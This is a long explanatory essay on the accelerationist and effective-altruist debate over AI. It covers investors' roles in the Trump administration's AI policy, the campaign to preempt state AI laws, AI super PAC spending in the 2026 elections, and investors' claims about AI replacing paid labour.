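Even if the physics were right, it would only describe what tends to happen, and what people should do doesn't follow from that alone. A commenter on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the ecosystem, which is reasoning most people would reject.

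In 1912, the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald drew a very different duty from thermodynamics. He wrote, "Waste not free energy; treasure it and make the best use of it", as quoted in *The Beginning and the End* (2013). Both men appeal to the same physics, so something else must explain why Ostwald valued thrift and Jezos values expansion.

If everything that evolves follows the will of the universe, then so do effective altruists, regulators and safety laws. A commenter on *the slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, says e/acc's supporters should explain why such people arise at all.

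Accelerationists can answer that resistance is futile because groups that restrain themselves will lose to groups that don't. This is a serious prediction, but it supports an enforceable agreement among competitors just as much as it supports acceleration. Accelerationists can also drop the appeal to the universe and hold that more conscious intelligence would be good. That position is clearer, and many effective altruists would agree with much of it.

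In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, calls himself a post-humanist and expects intelligence to move to "non-biological substrates" in order to spread to the stars. If conscious machines replaced humanity, he might count that as progress, while most people would see a catastrophe. Few investors advertise this implication of e/acc. Andreessen, by contrast, promises every child a tutor. An investor who uses the e/acc label because AI will help people needs a different argument from Verdon's.

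### Trust in markets

The better argument in the *Notes*, which doesn't depend on thermodynamics, is that markets should be trusted because no planner knows enough. Andreessen makes the same argument. Jezos and bayeslord add that information gets worse as it passes up a hierarchy, that corruption at the top affects everyone below, and that competition works best when competitors try different things.

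To show the value of variety, they cite a result from the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they summarise as average fitness rising in proportion to how much fitness varies. For example, suppose half the firms in a market grow by 10% a year and the other half, equally large at the start, don't grow. Average growth is 5% in the first year and about 5.2% in the second, because the growing firms then make up more of the market. If every firm grew by 5% a year, the average would stay at 5%.

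But the process selects for growth, which is not always beneficial. In the earlier example of a fund that refuses a safeguard, selection would favour the firm that skips six months of testing, because that firm is more likely to succeed. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) are more concerned about e/acc's "blind faith in markets" than about its faith in technology. A commenter more sympathetic to Jezos, in another LessWrong discussion, *based beff jezos and the accelerationists*, also thinks the main disagreement is whether markets produce good outcomes by themselves.

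Verdon's views on the concentration of power are mixed. He wants developers to release AI openly, which would spread power, instead of building it in secret. But he also defended billionaires on a podcast in December 2023, calling their wealth "kind of proof-of-stake voting" (Fortune, 2023). In a proof-of-stake cryptocurrency, people who put up more coins have more say in approving transactions. He seems to fear power held by governments and secretive labs much more than power that comes from wealth.

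### Catastrophe and defensive acceleration

Effective altruists' main reply is that trial and error works only if somebody survives the errors. Competitors can learn from a firm's failure, but nobody would learn from a mistake that killed everyone.

The earlier trade-off between delay and catastrophe favours caution even more when judged by e/acc's own values. If civilisation could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would take up one hundred-millionth of its future. Someone who wants as much intelligence in the universe as possible should accept the delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar calculation in 2003. Accelerationists can reply that a body powerful enough to impose a worldwide delay might never give up its power, and that permanent stagnation would be a greater loss than ten years. The argument then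 depends on how the risk of catastrophe compares with the risk of concentrated power, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares Andreessen's hopes for technology but argues that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that firms seeking profit won't automatically find the best direction. He proposed "d/acc", which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone control over them, such as vaccines and secure software. The "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. For instance, good air filters in public buildings would slow the spread of an engineered virus whoever had made it, and officials wouldn't have to decide which AI developers to trust.

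Defence may not keep up with threats. Air filters would not stop an AI system that took over computer networks, and some research helps both attackers and defenders. Someone also has to pay for protection that benefits everybody, which is why Buterin does not leave the choice to the market.

Buterin received comments on the essay from both camps. He thanked Jaan Tallinn, who funds work on catastrophic risk, and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Three years later he applied the same idea to a plan in which safety-minded labs would race ahead of less trusted developers and then push for a worldwide halt. He warned that the race could centralise decisions about AI and increase mistrust, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*.

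### One ideology or two?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres think the two camps have more in common than they admit. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL, which *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) expands as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements hope that technology will transform human beings or spread intelligence through space. Gebru and Torres trace them to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that people who promise an AI utopia and people who warn that AI could cause human extinction both justify building ever more powerful AI and distract from the people it already harms.

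E/acc is not in the acronym, but it resembles the movements that are. A supporter writes in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* that it is about "all the things we used to discuss in the extropian mailing lists". Extropians hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits, and Verdon's company is called Extropic. In China, Zheng Ge argues in an interview published in Huxiu's *4700亿美元蒸发后, 美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (2026) that accelerationists and effective altruists both want a small elite to make decisions about technology without democratic debate.

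The two movements have common origins but still disagree about catastrophic risk, so origins alone do not determine which risks people take seriously. The critique is more convincing about job loss, because neither movement made it a priority.

Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, worries that the public debate has absorbed the conclusion that AI will bring enormous changes "to which we can only adapt". By 2026, people outside these movements also had good reasons to expect enormous changes, but it doesn't follow that society can only adapt. A government that believes adaptation is the only option will plan retraining for displaced workers and may never ask whether employers should replace them so quickly.

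Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* goes further and treats both philosophies as a thin disguise for the industry's old impulses. If so, investors would be expected to act much the same whether or not they hold any philosophy.

### The OpenAI board crisis

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. A non-profit controlled OpenAI at the time, and investors had no vote on its board. Two of the four directors who removed Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, a funder with similar links, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

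Investors couldn't outvote the board, but they could make its decision very damaging. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. Thrive Capital had been arranging to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted as a director to remove Altman. Five days after the dismissal, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

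None of this required accelerationist beliefs. Investors had the same reason to protect their stakes whether or not they had heard of e/acc, and employees had shares to consider as well as any loyalty to Altman.

Within days, the investor Vinod Khosla, whose firm had backed OpenAI, helped frame the crisis as a clash between movements by publicly blaming the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. On November 27, Buterin described the dispute as the debate over techno-optimism playing out. According to Citation Needed, the crisis also helped bring the phrase "effective accelerationism" into the mainstream.

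Later evidence mostly suggests a more ordinary cause for Altman's dismissal, a breakdown of trust. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, reached that conclusion in March 2024 and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development, though OpenAI had an interest in that finding. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and directors can't oversee safety if they can't rely on what they are told. So safety was probably a factor in the directors' decision, but a desire to stop AI was not.

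The episode is strong evidence that investors could help reverse a decision by a board designed to be independent of them, but weak evidence that e/acc had any power. The episode's lasting effect may have been on the reputations of people who worried about catastrophe, because they now had to answer for a failed attempt to remove a popular chief executive.

### How "doomer" reached the White House

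"Doomer" is older than the dispute over AI. In the 2000s it described people who expected oil shortages to end industrial society, and it later became the name of a gloomy cartoon character in internet memes. "Decel" is short for "decelerationist" and echoes "incel", a word for men who resent having no sexual partners. In July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord wrote of "AGI alarmists" and "proponents of deceleration", but used neither "doomer" nor "decel".

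Investors soon helped spread effective accelerationism (e/acc). Before Forbes identified Verdon, he and bayeslord appeared anonymously on Moment of Zen, a podcast co-hosted by the investor Erik Torenberg. The episode included a segment on the "unpriced opportunity cost" of "doomerism". Verdon later appeared under his own name in an interview with the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale, who presented e/acc in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* as a counterforce to the "degrowth and doomer movements".

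David Sacks of the *All-In* podcast brought the word "doomer" into government. As the White House's AI adviser, he wrote on X in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". By September 2026 he was blaming a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" for alarm about AI, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). Officials seem to have adopted the word "decel" less.

That month, after the heads of several leading labs called for slower development, President Trump called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy". On September 14 he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, who was on stage at the *All-In* podcast's annual summit. "The whole thing is a hoax," Trump told him over the speakerphone (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). Huang was more careful, calling predictions of the end of the world "not grounded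 in science" but praising an Anthropic whistleblower's courage and saying that companies should slow down if they felt out of control.

In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) describes an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. The Defense Department joined in with the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

Sacks is an example of how language can pass directly from investors' podcasts into officials' speech. Trump's vocabulary came from elsewhere, since he had been calling other things a "hoax" for years. He also had his own reasons to dismiss the warnings, including competition with China and a stock market that depended on AI.

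The "doomer" label is useful to opponents of regulation because it is vague enough to cover both someone who expects extinction and someone who only wants independent testing. *The slow death of the accelerationist* recalls that technology enthusiasts used to dismiss economic risks, including job loss, as "doomerism" too. A politician who wants to avoid the label may therefore say less about extinction, testing and job loss.

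The campaign against effective altruism has not reassured the public about AI. In a *Politico* poll cited in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini writes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began. The labs were issuing their own warnings at the same time, so the campaign may not have caused the increase. But insults aimed at a small philosophical movement were unlikely to work well against the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

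### The movement in 2026

As an online community, e/acc has largely faded. The post *the slow death of the accelerationist* calls it "for the most part, dead" and dates its peak to the summer of 2024. It argues that believing in AI stopped being distinctive once everyone agreed that AI mattered, while AI's downsides became easier to see. Students who had been excited by chatbots were now worried about finding work.

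A commenter suggests instead that the movement faded because it got what it wanted, a technology industry free to build. Basu lends this some support by calling Trump an "AI accelerationist from the start". But the victory is incomplete, because some of the people building the most powerful systems now want to slow down. Verdon still had enough of a following in 2026 to debate Buterin as the representative of e/acc. The same commenter says Verdon's mixture of physics and economics was too deep for most of his supporters, who could demand an unregulated industry without it.

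## Investors in government, lobbying and elections

As the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks helped decide which rules AI companies would face while he and his venture firm still owned stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI. Other investors lobbied officials or spent money to influence elections. Much of this effort concerned whether states may write their own AI laws.

### From venture firms to the White House

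In December 2024, Trump chose Sacks, a co-founder of the venture firm Craft Ventures, to lead the president's council of outside science advisers and fill a new "czar" role for AI and cryptocurrency (McKenzie, 2024, *Tech VC to be Trump’s PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto ‘Czar’*).

Sacks started around January 20, 2025, as a special government employee, a temporary official who may work no more than 130 days in any 365, or about two and a half days a week. Such officials can keep an outside job, and Sacks remained a general partner at Craft. In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress asked him how many days he had worked. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2025), noted that 167 business days had passed since the inauguration. Craft had said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit.

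A federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the government can waive it. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the waiver Sacks received in March 2025, which covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". This let him work on rules for the whole crypto industry even if they changed the value of his investments. A second waiver covered AI.

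Sacks and Craft also divested more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which was his, according to Fortune (2025). Axios (2025) reported in June that he was selling his stakes in large AI companies such as Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. But in December he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Kathleen Clark, a law professor who studies government ethics, called the documents "sham ethics waivers". Sacks replied that the Office of Government Ethics had approved them and that the job had cost him a lot of money.

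Both could be right, because investors can lose money by selling some shares and still gain from a policy that makes the ones they keep more valuable. But Sacks's investments aren't needed to explain his opinions. He was already a technology investor with a popular podcast when Trump picked him, and Trump may have wanted an adviser who held those opinions.

Sacks's time as czar ended in March 2026 when he reached the 130-day limit, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). He continued as co-chair of the science council with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who once worked for Peter Thiel's investment firm. The council's new members included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Marc Andreessen. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described Sacks as Trump's top adviser on AI. He said of fears that AI could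 harm people, "I think this is becoming a panic."

Sriram Krishnan left a partnership at Andreessen Horowitz to become the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, and played a central role in the administration's AI action plan. He resigned effective at the end of June 2026 and planned to found an outside institution to work on AI policy, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026). Another Andreessen Horowitz partner, Scott Kupor, became head of the government's personnel office in July 2025, a job much less connected to AI.

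Krishnan's record shows that investors in office can do more than remove rules. In May 2026 he helped broker a voluntary agreement under which Google, Microsoft and xAI would let the government examine new models for 30 days before release. The review covers security risks, so a former venture capitalist helped bring official attention to at least some kinds of catastrophe.

Investors were also not always in charge. According to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, was the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months. Wiles came from political campaigns and lobbying, not a venture firm.

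### The campaign to override state laws

Preemption is the use of federal law to override state laws on the same subject. Andreessen called a patchwork of 50 sets of AI rules "a startup killer", and his firm, OpenAI and Google lobbied for preemption for months, saying that conflicting laws would slow American companies and help China. The argument has some force, since a firm with five employees can't easily follow 50 different laws. But states had passed only a little over 100 AI laws by the end of 2025, and Michigan Public reports that most of them dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) or required companies to disclose how their models work.

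Congress had passed no general AI law to replace those state laws. If they were overridden, an AI risk might get money, staff and plenty of discussion but no binding rules.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise had collapsed and he was clearly going to lose. Still, the vote was a serious defeat for the investors and companies that wanted to preempt state laws. By November, Republicans were looking for another way to pass the moratorium, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

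Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which Sacks had helped to shape. The order has two main provisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). One directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The other made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal programme to extend broadband.

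Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responds to each of the administration's moves by pointing out that an executive order can't repeal a state law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

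Lawsuits can influence legislation before a court rules on them. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a version that relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably gave legislators a reason to hurry, but the state had already delayed the original act once, so it might have weakened the act anyway.

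Sacks's role in the order is some of the best evidence that an investor in office made a difference. The White House had shelved the idea the first few times he proposed it, and Congress had rejected a version of it, but he kept proposing it until Trump signed. He also overcame opposition from Trump's own supporters, including his former chief strategist Steve Bannon, who lobbied against Sacks's policies and complained that opening a nail salon required ten times as many regulations as building AI. However, Trump had his own reasons to agree and may not have needed much persuading. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley as a "marriage of convenience" that has proved remarkably durable.

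### Where preemption stands

By the end of November 2026, the administration had an executive order, recommendations to Congress and the proposed trade commission statement, but no statute. The leading bill came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

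Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than the moratorium. It would stop states from putting "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, enforce laws that apply to everyone, and regulate the businesses and people who use AI, such as an employer that uses it to choose whom to dismiss.

The three areas are among the main ones in which states have tried to reduce catastrophic risk, so the bill could weaken rules on catastrophe while leaving most rules about work alone. Whether it does depends on whether Congress treats its own rules as a ceiling or a floor. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident and a state gave them three, a ceiling would cancel the state's deadline and a floor would keep it. On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published a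 summary that called for a floor.

That is close to the opposite of what the investors had sought. The change followed a Democratic election victory, but Democrats won for many reasons and AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January.

Lobbying records can't show how much Andreessen Horowitz spent on this campaign. Federal law requires organisations to report their lobbying every quarter, but each report gives one spending total for all subjects, and the firm also lobbies on crypto. Election spending is easier to trace because super PACs must report which race they spend money on.

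### The method borrowed from crypto

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The AI industry's model was Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Fairshake builds up a very large fund, uses some of it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and supports allies or possible allies in both parties.

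Fairshake's most famous target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who lost his seat in 2024. The group took credit almost at once, saying "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Brown was running in a state that Trump won easily, so he might have lost anyway. But other politicians had seen an industry spend heavily against him, and they could not be sure that the money had made no difference.

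The method depends on that uncertainty. Suppose a legislator thinks that sponsoring an AI safety bill carries a one-in-ten chance of becoming a target, and that an attack would lower their chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. Sponsoring a bill then lowers that chance by two points on average. If voters don't care about the subject, the legislator may drop the bill without the super PAC spending anything. If the bill is popular enough to raise the chance of re-election by three points, the legislator should sponsor it despite the threat.

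Crypto suited this method because few people vote based on a candidate's views on it. Fairshake could even run advertisements on other subjects. AI was a riskier issue because by 2026 many voters were angry about data centres and worried about their jobs.

Spending on allies in safe races also earns gratitude and lets the group claim a high success rate. A super PAC that supports 90 certain winners and 10 candidates who all lose has backed the winner 90% of the time, even if it changed no results.

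### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million in funding and commitments. Moore (2025) reports in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched it. Other backers included the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity. The group copied Fairshake's combination of super PACs and non-profits that campaign on issues. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, had been a Fairshake spokesman since 2023.

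Conway's support suggests how much the cause mattered to investors. A longtime Democratic donor, he angrily broke with Fairshake in 2024 because it was spending $12 million against Brown while Conway was trying to arrange crypto legislation with the Senate's Democratic leader. A year later he was funding a similar group alongside the same people.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz eventually gave the group $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The two Andreessen Horowitz founders' combined $50 million equals nearly half of the $107 million that AI-focused committees on all sides had raised by mid-August 2026, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026). Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among Leading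 the Future's biggest donors.

The rival network, Public First, started a few months later and supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with the network, on the condition that none of the money went to elections. The condition has limits, because the gift can free other donations for election spending.

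Investors have made Anthropic rich too, so the contest was not simply between the AI industry and its critics. Anthropic's support for regulation could be partly a business strategy, because it competes with OpenAI.

Meta also promised tens of millions of dollars for candidates in California, and *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) names another pro-industry committee, Innovation Council Action. Moore later reported that a non-profit backed by Andreessen and Brockman said it had $50 million to campaign for data centres in the states. Such non-profits usually don't have to name their donors, so any total for the industry's political spending is probably too low.

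### The race against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on safety at frontier AI labs. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's heavily Democratic 12th District, where the primary would effectively decide the winner.

Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million on primaries nationwide, according to Sledge. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42%, supporting or opposing Bores. Stan reports more than $8.1 million spent against him and about $15 million for him. Together, these figures slightly exceed Sledge's $21.3 million, perhaps because the two sources count different spending.

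Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher. The defeat of a legislator who had regulated AI was at most a partial success for Leading the Future, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. The group's money may have changed which supporter of AI safety went to Congress, but it did not give the district an opponent of regulation.

The effect on other politicians is hard to predict. Someone considering a similar law would see that the politician who wrote the RAISE Act drew $8 million in opposition spending, but also that he attracted almost twice as much in support and that his main rival found it useful to agree with him.

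### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, while crypto super PACs spent about $170 million. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the combined total at $250 million. The two industries share donors and methods, but a loss for one is not necessarily evidence about the other.

| | AI super PACs | Crypto super PACs |
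|---|---|---|
| Spending, 2026 elections | $79 million | $170 million |
| Most expensive contest | Democratic primary, New York's 12th District | Special election for the Senate, Ohio |
| Spending in that contest | $21.3 million, for and against Bores | $64 million, against Brown |
| Result | Bores lost to another supporter of AI safety | Brown won |

After the primaries, the AI networks mostly avoided close races. In an October 29 analysis, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future, the larger network, spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

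The competitive race it spent the most on was in South Carolina, where it put $4.8 million into supporting Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". That was 6% of the $79 million, so some of the money was probably spent after Sledge's count or on a race that forecasters had not yet rated as close.

Candidates in the safe seats would have won without the money, so their results are almost no evidence of its effect. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. The losers included Republicans backed by Public First, so voters don't seem to have been choosing between the networks' positions on AI. A national swing towards Democrats is a simpler explanation for these losses.

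According to White's figures, candidates backed by the crypto group Fairshake won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to backing candidates who lost. In Ohio, Brown returned to the Senate two years after Fairshake claimed credit for removing him.

The networks describe the results differently. A Fairshake spokesman told a crypto newsletter that the group had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. That figure is close to White's count but doesn't show where the victories came from. Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although many of its own candidates had also lost. The clearest admission from Leading the Future's side came in October, before the election, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said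 that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Altman doesn't run the group, but the president of his company is one of its main donors.

### Deterrence, backlash or little effect

Election results can't rule out that Leading the Future frightened legislators into abandoning AI bills, because those bills would leave no record. This is an old difficulty with measuring nondecisions. White thinks much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of them, and the same could be true of Leading the Future, which uses the same methods and shares a spokesman with them. Deterrence would also explain why it finished the election with just over $20 million in reserve, which it can use to threaten the next Congress.

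But the threat now looks weaker, because targets can attract wealthy defenders, as Bores did, and can come back, as Brown did. Two weeks after the election, Trahan proposed protecting stricter state laws, which suggests that at least one important legislator was not afraid.

Others think the spending backfired by drawing attention to AI. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign money, told Sledge the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout". Andrews, for example, used a nickname to attack Graham over the industry's support. Sledge suggests the Bores primary may have forced the industry to take a less public role.

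The networks' retreat from close races suggests that they feared a backlash, but it doesn't show that they had caused one. People had other reasons to dislike AI, including electricity bills and job losses, and Graham might have lost even without Leading the Future's involvement. Fairshake's strategy had also included spending on safe seats from the start, so some of the apparent retreat may have been the original plan.

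On the available evidence, the money had little effect on who won. Most of it went to safe seats in November or to primaries, and in the most expensive primary one supporter of AI safety defeated another. A super PAC still has its best chance of changing a result in a primary, because voters can't rely on party labels and fewer of them take part. Even a failed campaign could have changed what candidates said about AI, and Lasher's support for AI safety may have been partly a response to Bores.

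Investors' clearest success, the December 2025 executive order, came nearly a year before these elections. Sacks and Krishnan could make their case inside the White House, whereas super PACs had to persuade voters who increasingly disliked AI. That access depends on who is president, and a later president can revoke the order.

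## Job loss

Many of the voters AI super PACs tried to win over in 2026 were worried about their jobs. When investors explain which companies they want to fund, they count the wages that employers pay as revenue AI firms could win. But several of them respond to public fears by saying that AI won't cause lasting unemployment.

Both claims can be true, because someone who loses a job to a machine may find another job. But the more wage spending AI firms capture, and the faster they capture it, the more people have to find new work.

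### Wages as a market

Investors judge a start-up partly by its total addressable market, meaning what it could earn if it sold to every possible customer. In *Input Coffee, Output Code*, Andreessen Horowitz partner Rampell (2024) put the market for business software at $300 billion a year and called it "infinitesimal compared to the white-collar labor market". On its podcast, the firm gave the example of nursing, saying that the US labour market for nurses is worth over $600 billion a year, while the market for software made for nurses is close to zero.

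In *AI leads a service as software paradigm shift*, another venture firm, Foundation Capital, had already estimated the whole opportunity at $4.6 trillion within five years. Half of that is what employers worldwide pay staff in sales and marketing, software engineering, security and human resources, and the rest is what companies spend on outsourced services. Chen and Gupta (2024) repeated the figure for the firm that October, linking it to AI beginning "to eat into in-house salaries".

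The estimate is generous. It could count a programmer at an Indian outsourcing company twice, once as a salary and once as a service. It also values the work at today's prices, though AI firms would have to charge less to win customers. Sequoia's *Services* gives the example of a company that pays $10,000 a year for accounting software and $120,000 for an accountant. If an AI firm did the accountant's work for $30,000, it would turn $120,000 of wages into $30,000 of revenue, and the customer would save $90,000.

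Julien Bek, the Sequoia partner behind that example, made the argument in March 2026, according to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Julien Bek* (2026). He distinguishes a "copilot", which is a tool for professionals, from an "autopilot", which sells the finished work to the professional's customer. The market for an autopilot is "all labour spend in a category". He advises founders to begin with work that companies already outsource, because replacing a contractor is "a vendor swap", whereas "replacing headcount is a reorg". If founders follow this advice, many of the first people to lose work will be contractors' employees, and the companies buying the AI won't have to dismiss anyone themselves.

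Some of the revenue would come from neglected work rather than from existing workers' pay, and an AI system that does such work may displace nobody. Bek's list includes small supplier contracts that nobody currently bothers to negotiate. He also says that the United States has lost about 340,000 accountants in five years while demand for them has grown.

Investors were still making the pitch in July 2026, when the investment firm Activant published *The Digital Payroll*, a report on "moving AI out of the IT budget".

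### Mechanize

The start-up Mechanize went furthest. Its launch announcement, *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, April 2025), said the company would help bring about "the full automation of the economy". It called the potential market "absurdly large" because workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI agents practise office tasks. The agents receive a reward when they complete a task and try again when they fail. After enough attempts, they should learn to do what an employee does at a computer. The company sells to AI labs, so it could profit from automation without replacing any workers itself.

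Its announced backers were mostly well-known individuals, including the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, Stripe's co-founder Patrick Collison and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* also lists Jeff Dean, Google's AI chief, and notes that the company had no detailed plan for how society should handle the job losses. Asked about the ethics, Barnett said the benefits of a much richer society would outweigh the harm to people who lost their jobs.

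Besiroglu's reassurances, as Fortune reported, were that he expected wages to rise for work AI can't do and that people also have income from "rents, dividends, and government welfare". Someone who owns no property or shares would have only the last of these, and Mechanize can't promise government welfare.

### What Andreessen Horowitz tells each audience

Andreessen Horowitz's statements to investors can be compared with its statements to the public. In 2025 Rampell gave a talk called "Software is Eating Labor" at the firm's summit for its limited partners, the people whose money it invests. The a16z Podcast's summary of the talk says software will capture "trillions of dollars of value". In May 2026 his colleague David George published *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, which dismisses predictions of permanent mass unemployment as "bad economics and worse history".

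| Date | Speaker | Main audience | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Andreessen | Public | AI cannot raise unemployment, because regulation keeps it out of most of the economy |
| June 2023 | Andreessen | Public | Technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will" |
| August 2024 | Rampell | Founders and businesses | White-collar pay dwarfs software spending, but white-collar work will not end |
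| 2025 | Rampell | Limited partners | Software will capture trillions by changing the economy |
| May 2026 | George | Public | AI will eliminate some jobs without causing lasting mass unemployment |

The contrast is real, but the firm has expressed both messages publicly. It released the talk to its limited partners as a podcast, and Rampell's 2024 post contained both messages. George also admitted that AI is "an existential threat" to some jobs and that the transitions may be painful. The firm's partners emphasise different parts of the same position, that AI will take over much paid work and that people will find other things to do.

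In March 2023, Andreessen wrote that AI could not raise overall unemployment because it was "already illegal across most of the economy", according to Fortune (2023). That argument does not fit well with his firm's heavy spending since then to keep AI regulation light. If rules protect workers, removing them would weaken that protection, at least in fields such as health care and education. By June he was relying on a different argument, which does not depend on regulation.

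### The lump-of-labour argument

The St. Louis Fed's *Examining the “Lump of Labor” Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020) defines the "lump of labour" fallacy as the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. Someone who believes this will think that every task a machine takes over leaves less work for people. Andreessen replies that machines lower prices, so customers have money left to spend on other things, and that this spending creates new jobs. He adds that wages rise because employers compete for workers who produce more.

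For example, twenty bookkeepers in a town might earn $50,000 each, so their customers pay $1 million a year. If an AI firm offers to do all the bookkeeping for $200,000, the bookkeepers lose their jobs, but the customers have $800,000 to spend on things they previously went without, such as home repairs and child care. That pays for 16 jobs at $50,000 each. If the AI firm also spends its $200,000 in the town, that pays for the other four, and the town has more repairs and child care while still getting its bookkeeping done.

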